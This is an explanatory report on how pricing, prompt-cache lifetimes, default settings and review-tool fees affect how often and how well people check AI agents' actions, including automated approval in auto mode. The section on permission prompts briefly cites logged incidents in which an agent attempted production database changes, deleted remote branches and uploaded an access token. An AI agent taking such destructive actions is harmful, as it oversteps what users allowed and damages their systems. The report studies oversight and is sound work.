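# How Pricing and Product Design Affect Human Review of AI Agents

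## What human review of an agent consists of and what it costs

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its mistakes do damage without a person acting on them first, so the companies that sell agents usually give users a way to check their agent's actions. In human review, a person examines an action the agent has proposed or finished, and can stop, change or undo it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the broader term human oversight, which also covers monitoring. They point out that an agent's overseer is often its user, who has their own work to finish at the same time.

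Reviewing an agent's work takes attention, delays the task and sometimes adds to the bill. The vendor (the company that sells the agent) determines much of this burden through its prices, default settings and screen design. These choices therefore affect how often and how well people check the agent.

### Where a person can check one coding task

A developer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to add a phone number to customer accounts. The agent would have to add a column to the customer database, add a field to a web form and write a few tests.

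The plan offers the earliest chance to catch a mistake. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which it reads the shop's files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the developer approves. xAI's *Plan Mode* works similarly, and its documentation recommends it for unclear or high-impact work but advises skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. A plan is short, and correcting it takes little work because no code exists yet. But the agent may not follow it. Several of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) judged the finished work by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Approval also doesn't prove that anyone read the plan. *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve a file-by-file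 plan. Engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated, which could mean that the plans were good or that the engineers only skimmed them.

The permission prompt comes next. It is a message that halts the agent until the user approves or refuses one action. In our example, the agent is about to run the command that adds the database column. If the command points at the live customer database instead of a test copy, it does the damage as soon as it runs, so only a check beforehand can prevent it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents of this kind from the company's own log, including attempted changes to the structure of a production database, deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared server) and an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster. In Manual mode, Claude Code halts before most actions that edit files,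 run commands or reach the network. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor used to start in this mode, but they now start in auto mode, where a separate model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

Developers can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% reported watching the output and stepping in when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, however, developers rarely watched a run at all. The samples may explain part of the difference. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at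 one large technology company, most handed over small tasks that finished quickly, and the interviews took place a year before the survey. Developers may also overstate how diligent they are. Anthropic usage figures reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber show that new users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, even though experienced users let far more actions run without approval. One of the interviewed developers found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop, rewrite the request and start over.

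Last, the developer can read the finished change, normally as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The interviewed developers talked about this form of review the most, and they found it hard. They understood the code less well because they had not written it, and each time the agent made a correction, they had to reread everything in case something else had changed. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

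A diff also leaves out most of what the agent did. A command that wipes a database table or a step that reads a file of passwords may not show up in the code. Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

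Users do some checking before the task begins, by setting standing rules that allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. One interviewed developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, notes that with a standing approval, people exercise judgment when they grant the approval rather than when the agent acts. A single decision, careful or careless, then covers hundreds of later actions.

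### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, and d is the detection rate, the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer stops. L is the loss that stopping the action prevents, and c is the review cost, everything that one check uses up. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for deciding which machine-read figures a person should look at. It compares the expected loss from accepting a figure at once with the review cost plus the expected loss from errors that remain after review. The rules are equivalent because the chance that a figure is wrong and the reviewer misses the error is p × (1 − d).

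The cost of review has three parts: reviewer time, delay, and billed charges. Reviewer time is the easiest to price. Delay is how long the agent waits for the reviewer, which may be seconds if the developer is at the screen or an hour if they are at lunch. Its cost depends on whether anyone needed the result sooner. Billed charges are what the review adds to the invoice, for example when a pause makes the model's next request more expensive.

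Counting only reviewer time, answering the database prompt costs $0.25 if it takes 15 seconds and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. If one such action in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful one costs $2,000 to repair, the expected loss per action is $2.00. A developer who would catch half of the harmful actions avoids $1.00 of that loss on average, while one who would catch 5% avoids only $0.10, less than the review costs. Review saves money only if the developer catches more than 12.5% of harmful actions, so whether the prompt is worth answering depends on how much attention the developer gives it.

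An inattentive person may click after two seconds rather than fifteen, but at these stakes even the faster click loses money. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding a fault within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. Someone who reaches a detection rate of 0.5 in fifteen seconds has a κ of about 22 seconds. For that person, each further second adds less than the one before, and after about 37 seconds, when detection has reached 82%, another second costs more than it saves. Someone who reaches only 0.05 in fifteen seconds has a κ of nearly five minutes, and even that person's first second costs more than it saves.

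The formula also implies that, as long as checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who knows p and spends the optimal time on each action lets harmful actions through at a rate that does not depend on p. In the example, that rate is about 1 in 5,500. If the agent becomes safer, this reviewer spends less time checking, so the work speeds up but the rate stays the same. Making detection easier, which means a smaller κ, does lower the rate. The exact result depends on that detection curve, and Lijo finds that under some other curves it holds only roughly or fails. But it explains why making a prompt easier to judge can do more for safety than making the agent somewhat better.

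All of this assumes that the user knows p, and hardly anyone does. To show with 95% confidence that harmful actions are rarer than 1 in 5,500, the rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile here, the developer would need some 16,600 fully audited actions in a row without a harmful one. People rely on impressions instead. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong impression by having an AI model check drafts written by another model. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a model that had been given explicit costs, so the experiment tests the logic more than it tests how people behave.

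The condition also treats each action separately, though an early mistake can make later steps wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple cost model. When errors do not spread, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the review cost, and none otherwise. When errors do spread, some review is worthwhile even for a low-stakes agent. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the review cost still warrants review of about a fifth of its actions. The paper offers the model as a way of thinking about the problem and does not estimate it from data.

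### Herley's argument for ignoring advice

The same problem arose in computer security well before agents. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users were right to ignore instructions about passwords and browser warnings, though this was usually put down to laziness. Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have been hit by an attack. He wrote that advice does more harm than good unless its burden is smaller than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is the review condition with his reduction in the chance of harm in place of p × d.

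By his calculation, if an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, advice that prevents it entirely is worth following only if it takes each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day. For phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up a password, he used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Browser warnings about faulty security certificates were even less worthwhile, because as far as he could determine, every one that users saw was a false alarm. When the chance of an attack is that close to zero, almost any time spent on the warnings is more than they save.

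Herley objected that security experts gave no weight to users' effort and described the worst case, although users experience the average one. He did not think security was worthless, and he added a note that his paper did not encourage people to ignore security policies. His later essay *More is Not the Answer* (2016) argues that anyone who wants users' attention must show that the benefit outweighs the effort, and should turn to users only after exhausting other solutions.

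The structure of Herley's argument fits agents well, since permission prompts also take a little effort every day to guard against a rare loss. His use of averages fits less well. He was judging uniform advice for some 180 million people, most of whom had little at stake on a given day, whereas each prompt concerns one particular action, and altering a customer database can do far more harm than formatting a file. The fact that the average prompt is harmless therefore doesn't justify ignoring every prompt.

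There is also some reason to doubt that developers adjust their attention to the stakes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the questionnaire. Of the people who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. A survey cannot show what caused either pattern, but if people were weighing L correctly, one would expect the opposite.

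### When other people bear the loss

Those developers could be acting rationally if much of L falls on others. Herley describes such a case. American banks generally refunded customers for fraudulent online transfers, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days. He observes that if the bank bears the entire loss, customers save no money by avoiding phishing. He used the point to explain why customers make so little effort. He did not claim that they make too little, but the review condition allows that conclusion once the bank's loss is counted too.

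In the database prompt example, the developer might bear $400 of the $2,000 loss, in lost evenings and embarrassment, while the employer and its customers bear the rest. At a detection rate of 0.5, the check is then worth $0.20 to the developer and $1.00 to everyone together. Because the check costs $0.25, a developer who counts only their own losses will skip it, even though its total benefit is four times its cost.

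Some checks are not worthwhile even when losses to other people are counted. Herley recalculated his phishing figures as if users bore all of the estimated $60 million in annual US losses. The loss came to 33 cents per person per year, still far too little to justify a daily routine. Users check too little only when the time a check takes is worth less than the full loss but more than their own share of it. This may often be the case with agents at work, because the employee who clicks "approve" seldom owns the database that could be damaged.

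A vendor can influence every term in the condition. Standing rules and automated reviewers change p because they determine which actions reach the user. AWS advises letting read-only operations through and saving human approval for riskier ones, since sending everything to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. What a prompt displays and how many prompts came before it affect d. A sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, reduces L, as does a reliable undo. Finally, c depends on the billing rules, how long the agent sits idle, and how easy the default settings make checking.

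## What the bill charges while the agent waits for a person

An agent halted at a permission prompt does no work, and on some services the wait costs almost nothing. On others, a pause of more than a few minutes makes the agent's next request many times more expensive. This happens because of how agents send text to a model and how vendors price text that the model has recently processed.

### Why a late answer can cost more

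Vendors charge for model use by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. The model stores nothing between requests, so Anthropic explains that each Claude Code request contains everything so far: the system's instructions, the project notes, all earlier messages, the files the agent has read and the output of the commands it has run. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* gives the example of a small job, fixing a failing test. The agent reads the test, reads the code it covers, edits the code, runs the test and writes a summary. This takes five requests, each of which includes the whole conversation up to that point.

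The prompt cache lowers the cost of resending a conversation with each request. The vendor stores its processing of the conversation, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses the stored work and charges less for that part. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that normally, in a conversation of N messages, all but the latest come from the cache.

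Anthropic's guide and price list, *Prompt caching*, lists a default lifetime of five minutes for stored work, or one hour at a higher price. Each request that uses the cache restarts that period. If no request arrives in time, the customer pays to process and store the whole conversation again on the next one.

Anthropic sets its cache prices as multiples of a model's ordinary input price. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times that price, and storing it for an hour costs twice that price. Reading it back usually costs a tenth. With a model priced at $5 per million input tokens, a conversation of 200,000 tokens costs $0.10 to read if the developer answers before the five-minute cache expires, and $1.25 to store again if the answer comes later.

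Some newer models have a wider gap, because Anthropic has cut the price of reading from the cache to a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and to a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. For the same 200,000 tokens, the next request costs:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Answer in time | Five-minute cache expired | One-hour cache expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $5 model at the usual multiples | $5 | $0.10 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
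| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.04 | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.04 | $2.00 | $3.20 |

The Fable 5.2 row uses the input and cache-read prices from the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) and applies the usual multipliers for cache writes. If the person answers late, this part of the request costs 12.5 times as much on the $5 model, 25 times on Opus 5.5 and 50 times on Fable 5.2.

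The developer also has less than five minutes to answer before the cache expires. The five minutes start when the agent sends a request, and the agent can't send its next request until the approved command has finished, so the model's response time and the command's running time both count. If the model spends two minutes writing its proposal and the command runs for 90 seconds, the developer has 90 seconds to decide. Anthropic has dealt with one version of this problem. Since November 2026, when a background subagent (a helper agent with its own conversation) runs a command for more than three minutes, Claude Code moves the command to the background so that the cache doesn't expire.

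These rules apply to any pause, and none mentions human review, so it is an inference that a slow review triggers the charge. Anthropic describes a similar case when it recommends the one-hour cache for long chats in which the user may not respond within five minutes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports 1-hour duration for prompt caching* (2026) also recommends the one-hour option on Bedrock, a service for running AI models, for users who interact less often.

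A permission prompt may add no charge even if the developer is away for an hour. Without the prompt, the agent might have finished while the developer was out, and the cache would have expired before the next message anyway. The prompt adds to the bill if the agent would still have been working when the developer came back, or if the developer would have had nothing more to ask.

Acting on the result of a review seldom costs extra. In Claude Code, a developer can switch permission modes or add a standing rule about particular commands without losing the cache. Going back to an earlier point in the conversation is also cheap, because everything before it is still cached. One exception is the opusplan setting, which uses an Opus model to plan and a Sonnet model to carry out the plan. Each model has its own cache, so when the developer approves the plan, Sonnet has to process the whole conversation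 from the start. At Sonnet 5.5's five-minute price, that costs $0.50 for 200,000 tokens.

### Who gets five minutes and who gets an hour

Claude Code sets the cache lifetime based on how the developer pays. Subscribers who are still within their plan's allowance get one hour for their main conversation. Subscribers who have used up the allowance and are paying for extra use with credits get five minutes, as do developers who pay by the token through an API key or a cloud provider. Subagents get five minutes however the developer pays, and their actions can also wait for the user's permission.

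A subscriber who runs out of allowance and continues on credits has less than five minutes, instead of up to an hour, to answer a prompt before the cache expires. Anthropic makes the switch because the shorter cache is cheaper to write, which suits someone who works without long breaks but not someone who spends ten minutes reading a diff. In a session that grows to 200,000 tokens on Opus 5.5, storing everything for an hour instead of five minutes costs an extra $0.60, while letting the five-minute cache expire once at that length costs an extra $0.96. A single long review near the end of the session is therefore enough to make the one-hour cache cheaper. Developers can select the one-hour cache themselves if they know about the setting.

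Subscribers don't see a price for each request, but an expired cache still uses up some of their allowance. In October 2026 Anthropic added a warning to its Pro and Max plans. It appears when resuming an inactive conversation would use a noticeable share of the five-hour usage limit, and it offers a new conversation instead. The warning appears when the user returns, which is too late to keep the cache from expiring.

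The same month, Anthropic introduced idle compaction, which reduces the cost of returning late to a conversation. When a conversation of at least 200,000 tokens has been idle in the terminal for about 54 minutes, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, shortly before the one-hour cache expires. The model has to reread the conversation to write the summary. On Opus 5.5, reading 200,000 tokens costs $0.04 while they are cached and $0.80 afterwards, plus the cost of writing the summary. Claude Code then sends the summary with the user's next message instead of the full conversation. Anthropic later extended the feature to VS Code and its own desktop app, where Claude Code prepares a summary but uses it only if the cache has expired.

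Idle compaction makes returning to a session cheaper, but the summary loses detail. dsebastien warns in *Claude Code Prompt Caching* that a summary may leave out a failed approach, an exact error message or a constraint that the user mentioned once. A developer who spends an hour on a difficult diff and returns with questions may find that the agent can no longer explain why it made a change. Users can turn the feature off, or write the summary themselves before they leave and specify what it should keep. Idle compaction does not run for users on the five-minute cache.

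### The dispute over the shorter lifetime

In spring 2026, users accused Anthropic of shortening Claude Code's cache lifetime from one hour to five minutes on March 6 without telling them. They estimated that their monthly costs rose by 15% to 53%. In *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs*, recca0120 (2026) wanted more proof than other people's bills and examined the logs on their own machine. The logs showed the March 6 change and a second change on April 9, when all subagent requests began using the five-minute cache.

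Logs are better evidence here than bills, because Claude Code's usage data counts five-minute and one-hour writes separately, while a bill can rise for many reasons, including a Claude Code bug that spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26 change meant to make resuming a session after more than an hour faster and cheaper. Since the cache would have expired anyway, Claude Code would remove the model's older reasoning from the conversation once, leaving less text to process. Because of the bug, it kept removing reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Each removal also changed the stored text, so later requests missed the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits drained faster than expected. It fixed the bug on April 10 and reset all subscribers' limits on April 23. Some of the 15% to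 53% may therefore be due to the bug.

The bug affected only people who left a session idle for more than an hour, which would include anyone who took that long over a review. 6keZbCECT2uB objected even to the change Anthropic had intended, because they often left sessions for hours or days and expected to resume them with the full context.

Cherny responded to the complaints on April 12, in a Hacker News thread about *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026). He wrote that Claude Code used a one-hour cache for the main agent, and that people who left their computer for more than an hour and then continued often missed the cache entirely. A miss was expensive in conversations that could run to a million tokens. He added that Anthropic had begun to prompt users to clear old sessions before continuing and was considering a default limit of 400,000 tokens.

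According to dsebastien's notes on a thread that Cherny posted the next day, Anthropic chose the cache lifetime separately for each type of request. It kept subagents on five minutes because users rarely resume them, so paying more for a one-hour write would usually bring no benefit. Anthropic expected only small savings from choosing well. The notes also say that Anthropic was setting the lifetime through experiments, and that Claude Code used five minutes for everything if a user had turned off usage reporting. Two people with the same subscription could therefore have had different lifetimes, so Cherny and the users could both have been right about the main conversation.

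Anthropic's argument is sound for a subagent that does one job and ends. On Opus 5.5, storing the subagent's 50,000 tokens for an hour costs $0.40 instead of $0.25, and no later request reads them. The argument is much weaker for a conversation in which a person is supposed to read something and reply. Anthropic's current defaults reflect this difference for subscribers within their allowance, but not for developers who pay by the token. In April, Anthropic added a setting that lets those developers turn on the one-hour cache for API keys and cloud providers.

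### Services that stop charging during the wait

An agent also needs a computer to run on, and a vendor can suspend most of the charge for it while a person decides. For example, AWS Lambda runs customers' programs without requiring them to rent a server. Its durable functions can save their progress, stop, and continue when an answer arrives, and AWS doesn't charge for running time while they are stopped.

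AWS illustrates its prices with an insurer that processes a million claims a month. A program spends 30 seconds analysing each claim with a language model, waits seven days for an adjuster's decision, and takes two seconds to start the payment. AWS says that only high-value claims need an adjuster, but its calculation includes a seven-day wait for every claim. The total is $490.46, excluding language model fees. The last column below shows how much of the total comes from the wait, calculated from AWS's unit prices.

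| Charge | Monthly cost | Due to the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | $421.34 | $0.00 |
| Starting the program, and restarting it after the wait | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Recording each start, step and wait | $32.00 | $8.00 |
| Writing data | $26.00 | $8.00 |
| Keeping data | $10.92 | $3.64 |
| **Total** | **$490.46** | **$19.84** |

The wait adds about $20 for a million claims, or two thousandths of a cent per claim. Only the $3.64 for storing data depends on how long the adjuster takes, so a second week would add another $3.64. If AWS charged its normal running rate for those seven days, each claim would cost about $8 and the month's bill would exceed $8 million.

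Paying the adjusters costs far more than keeping the agent waiting. If an adjuster spends ten minutes on each claim, a million claims a month take 166,667 hours, the work of roughly a thousand full-time employees. At an assumed $40 an hour, those hours cost $6.7 million a month, more than 300,000 times the charge for waiting. With this kind of billing, the insurer has no reason to hurry adjusters to reduce its computing bill.

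The example is cheap partly because no step after the approval requires a language model. If an agent with a 20,000-token conversation had to continue reasoning when the adjuster answered seven days later, any Anthropic cache would have expired. Processing the conversation again on Opus 5.5 with the five-minute cache would cost about $0.10 per claim, or $100,000 for the million claims. An insurer can avoid that expense by having the agent finish its reasoning before a person looks at the claim, so that ordinary software can carry out the decision.

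AWS also has a service for running agents, AgentCore, with two ways to pay. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* includes an example of a customer support agent whose sessions last ten minutes. For nine of those minutes, the agent is waiting for the model, other software or a person. Under the microVMs option, AWS charges for processor time only during the one active minute, which comes to $0.0021. Memory, which AWS continues to charge for during the wait, adds $0.0046, although AWS takes back memory that has been idle for two minutes. A gigabyte of memory held for an hour costs less than two cents.

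The other option, Instances, reserves a machine, and AWS charges for it until someone stops it. The machine in AWS's example costs $0.32 an hour, including the management fee. If an agent asks for approval at six in the evening and the developer answers at eight the next morning, the wait costs $4.53, unless other agents are using the same machine.

### The charge beside the reviewer's time

On Opus 5.5, letting the five-minute cache expire in a 200,000-token conversation adds $0.96 to the bill, equal to about one minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour. The added charge grows with the length of the conversation. At 20,000 tokens it is $0.10, or six seconds of the developer's time. On Fable 5.2, it is $9.80 at a million tokens, or nearly ten minutes.

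An expired cache matters more when the check itself is short. A developer who spends twenty minutes reading a diff has used $20 worth of time, and the expired cache adds about 5%. In the earlier database example, a fifteen-second check cost $0.25 and avoided an expected loss of $1.00. If the developer is in a meeting when the prompt appears and answers ten minutes later, the cache has expired and the same check costs $1.21. The developer examines the command just as carefully, but the check now costs more than the loss it is expected to avoid.

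The five-minute cache therefore adds the most to the cost of short checks that people answer late, and little to the cost of long, careful ones. Developers could avoid the charge by staying at the screen, which takes up their working time, or by letting the agent act without asking. With the one-hour cache, an answer within the hour costs no more than an immediate one, but storing the conversation costs more. A ten-minute meeting would add the extra dollar to the bill of a developer who pays by the token on default settings, but nothing to the bill of a subscriber within the allowance.

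## What it costs to buy a check or pass a case to a person

Some vendors sell checks as a product. A developer who finds a long diff hard to read can pay for an AI tool that also reads it and points out likely bugs. In customer service, a business may pay its vendor a fee when an AI agent passes a case to staff. These prices affect how often developers get help checking code and how often staff see customers' cases.

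### How vendors charge for reviewing a pull request

Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared version of the code. Colleagues can read the changes and comment before anyone merges them. The author can add more changes in the meantime, and each upload is called a push.

Anthropic's Code Review, which it sells to Team and Enterprise customers, runs several agents over a pull request and posts their findings as comments beside the code. It neither approves nor blocks the change, so a person still decides. At its launch in March 2026, TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reported that reviewing a typical pull request cost about $15 to $25 and took around 20 minutes. Anthropic still lists the same average price, on top of the subscription. It bills by the token, so larger changes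 cost more.

On June 1, the code-hosting service GitHub began metering reviews by its Copilot assistant in two ways (GitHub, 2026). Each review uses AI credits, which pay for tokens and are worth a cent each. Reviews of private code also use minutes on GitHub Actions, the service whose machines run the review. GitHub's *How model pricing works* estimates that the credits for an average review cost $0.25 on the Lite setting, $1.50 on Balanced and $10 on Max. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Max uses eight review agents. A single Balanced review can cost from $0.25 to $5, and developers can't work out the price beforehand because GitHub doesn't disclose which model it uses.

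CodeRabbit charges by the seat. Its cheapest plan with pull request reviews costs $30 per developer per month, or $24 with annual billing, and includes up to five reviews per developer per hour. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also used to charge by the seat for its reviewer, Bugbot. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) announced a switch from the $40 monthly seat to usage-based billing, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50 per run, starting with each customer's first renewal after June 8.

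Reviews can also be free, at least for a while. In August 2026, the *AI Code Review Cost Simulator* from Codacy, which sells a flat-rate competitor, listed Google's Gemini Code Assist as free on GitHub during its preview. Codacy did not expect the price to last.

### The monthly bill for 200 pull requests

Suppose a team of ten developers opens 200 pull requests a month and pushes four more times to each. A tool that reviews every push does 1,000 reviews a month, counting the one when each pull request opens. A tool that reviews each pull request once does 200. A tool that reviews only on request does 50 if the developers request reviews on a quarter of their pull requests.

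| Service | 50 reviews, on request | 200 reviews, once each | 1,000 reviews, every push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | $750–1,250 | $3,000–5,000 | $15,000–25,000 |
| Copilot, Lite | $16 | $62 | $310 |
| Copilot, Balanced | $78 | $312 | $1,560 |
| Copilot, Max | $503 | $2,012 | $10,060 |
| Cursor Bugbot | $50–75 | $200–300 | $1,000–1,500 |
| CodeRabbit, monthly billing | $300 | $300 | $300 |

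GitHub's estimates exclude Actions minutes, so the Copilot rows add six cents per review, assuming ten minutes at GitHub's rate of $0.006 a minute for a standard Linux machine. This makes little difference except on Lite. All the figures compare only price, though a $20 review may find bugs that a $1.50 review misses.

The Copilot rows also leave out the credits and minutes the team has already paid for. By Codacy's figures, each Copilot Business seat comes with 1,900 credits a month, shared across the team. Ten seats provide $190 worth, enough for about 126 Balanced reviews. The GitHub Team plan includes 3,000 Actions minutes, more than 200 reviews would use. A team that used its credits and minutes only for reviews would therefore pay an extra $110 for one Balanced review of each pull request, instead of $312. Most teams also use the credits to write code.

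Cursor used to charge by the seat, and ten seats cost $400 a month. Under its new pricing, a team that reviews each pull request once pays less than that, while a team that reviews every push pays two and a half to nearly four times as much.

The thoroughness setting can change the bill as much as the number of reviews does. In October 2026, GitHub changed the default from Lite to Balanced, which raised the average credit charge sixfold for anyone who had never chosen a setting (*Copilot code review*, 2026). The following month, it added an Adaptive setting, which reviews routine changes quickly and spends longer on pull requests that need it.

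### What each trigger leaves unchecked

A tool that reviews a pull request only when it opens won't check later changes unless someone requests another review. In the online shop example, the review might find that the new form accepts phone numbers with letters in them. The coding agent might then push a fix that stops existing customers from saving their address, and the tool would not check that fix by default.

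Reviewing every push covers the fix but costs five times as much in this example. It is cheaper to open the pull request as a draft and mark it ready only when the work is finished. Anthropic's once-only setting and Copilot's basic automatic setting both run at that point, so the one review covers nearly final code. However, the developer learns of a mistaken approach only after building on it.

On-request review covers only the pull requests that someone thought worth checking. According to GitHub, Copilot works this way unless a user or an administrator turns on automatic reviews. Anthropic suggests its own manual setting for busy projects. Reviewing on request saves a lot of money, but a buggy change that looks harmless gets no review, and the person who judges it harmless may be the one who asked the agent to write it.

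Spending limits also leave gaps in review. When an organization reaches its monthly cap, Anthropic skips the review and posts a comment saying so. GitHub blocks Copilot reviews when the budget that pays for them runs out. Pull requests that arrive later that month then go without a check, however risky they are.

### Rationing, and what a flat fee leaves scarce

Charging per review gives users a reason to save reviews for higher-stakes changes. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of containing a serious bug, a review halves the chance that the bug gets through, and reading the findings takes two minutes, worth $2 at $60 an hour. A $20 review is worth buying only if the bug would cost more than $880. For a Balanced Copilot review at $1.56, the threshold is about $142. For one more CodeRabbit review within the plan's limits, it is $80, because the review adds no charge and only the reader's time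 counts.

In Shadesman (2026), *The new usage-based Bugbot pricing punishes iterative workflows and power users*, a Cursor customer describes this effect. They had Bugbot review every push, seven to ten times per pull request. At 20 pull requests a month, they expected to pay $150 to more than $200 instead of $40. They predicted that developers would switch to a single review just before merging. Another customer in the thread had already turned Bugbot off, complaining that each run cost a few dollars and that the bill didn't show which pull request each charge was for.

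These are complaints by two annoyed customers, and people whose bills fell had little reason to post. No study found so far measures how prices affect the quality of review, for code or for customer service. People will probably buy fewer reviews when each one costs money, but we don't know whether they will drop the right ones. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, since higher stakes were not associated with closer review.

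Who pays within a team can also affect whether developers request reviews. GitHub charges an automatic review to the author of the pull request by default, and a requested one to whoever asked for it. A developer who requests a Copilot review of a colleague's risky change spends credits they could have used for their own work, while the whole company benefits. The company can remove this conflict by choosing to be billed instead. Shadesman had the same worry about Bugbot, which would draw on the allowance they used for writing code.

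Under a flat fee, customers have no price reason to limit reviews, but each review still uses computing power, so the vendor has to limit them some other way. CodeRabbit's *Review rate limits* describes an allowance that shrinks with heavy use. On the cheapest plan, a developer with fewer than 30 reviews in the past week gets five new ones an hour, and a developer with 60 or more gets one an hour. The example team would stay below 30, at about 23 reviews per developer per week. But if a single agent account opened every pull request, the team's 230 or so weekly reviews would all count against that account, and buying more seats would not help.

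When a developer hits the rate limit, CodeRabbit posts a comment to explain that no review ran. It also adds a check titled "Review rate limited", which passes so that it never blocks a merge. A colleague who looks only for a green mark could think the tool had read the code.

Free reviews also go unread. CodeRabbit reviews every push by default, pausing after five reviewed commits (saved sets of changes). On most projects a review takes more than five minutes, and if a developer pushes again before it finishes, CodeRabbit discards the result. Three pushes in ten minutes can therefore use up three reviews and produce feedback from only one. The company also warns that often nobody opens the feedback on unfinished work. Under a flat fee, requesting another review adds no charge, but someone still has to read it, and a long list of comments on outdated code makes that less likely.

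A cheap automated review can also replace a person's. Many teams require a colleague to approve each pull request, and GitHub has a preview feature, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval meet that requirement. If a colleague would spend 20 minutes on the diff, worth $20, a $1.50 approval would save $18.50 on a budget that doesn't count the bugs only the colleague would have caught. GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's reviews with a human review.

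### Automated approval at no charge

Prices also affect checks on single actions. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens for each action, and users originally paid for them. On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging for these tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Auto mode remained optional for customers on the Enterprise plan, the API and the cloud platforms. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month and to drop the charge for the automated reviewer for them too. In an October 22 update, it said Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became their organization's default, but it did not mention the charge. It is unclear whether these customers still pay it.

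On plans that no longer charge for it, automated approval costs the user nothing extra, while manual approval still takes time and sometimes adds a cache charge. This difference favours leaving the decision to the automated reviewer, whatever the action. That makes sense for routine commands, but Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which means spending the time and paying any cache charge.

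### Who pays when an agent hands a case to a person

In customer service, a handoff is the transfer of a case from the agent to a person, usually an employee of the business that uses the agent. Intercom sells an agent called Fin, which an online shop might use to answer shoppers' questions. Until March 2026, Intercom charged the shop only for resolutions, cases in which the shopper confirmed that Fin had solved the problem or didn't ask for more help. If Fin collected all the details of a complaint and then passed it to an employee, Intercom earned nothing for that case.

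On March 12, Intercom began charging for "outcomes", which include some handoffs. The notice from Fin (2026) gives the reason that the agent can be useful even when the business doesn't want it to finish the case. The new charge applies to procedures, which are multi-step instructions that the shop writes for a particular kind of case. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, and its rules work out as follows:

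| What happens | Does Intercom charge? | Whom the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure reaches a step that passes the case to an employee or an automated workflow | Yes, $0.99 | Intercom, which earns a fee for the handoff |
| Fin hands off because of guidance written for one procedure | Yes | Intercom, as above |
| The shopper asks for a person, even midway through a procedure | No | The shop, which avoids a fee |
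| The shopper seems frustrated and Fin hands off by default | No | The shop, as above |
| A general escalation rule applies | No | The shop, which can send any class of case to staff without a fee |
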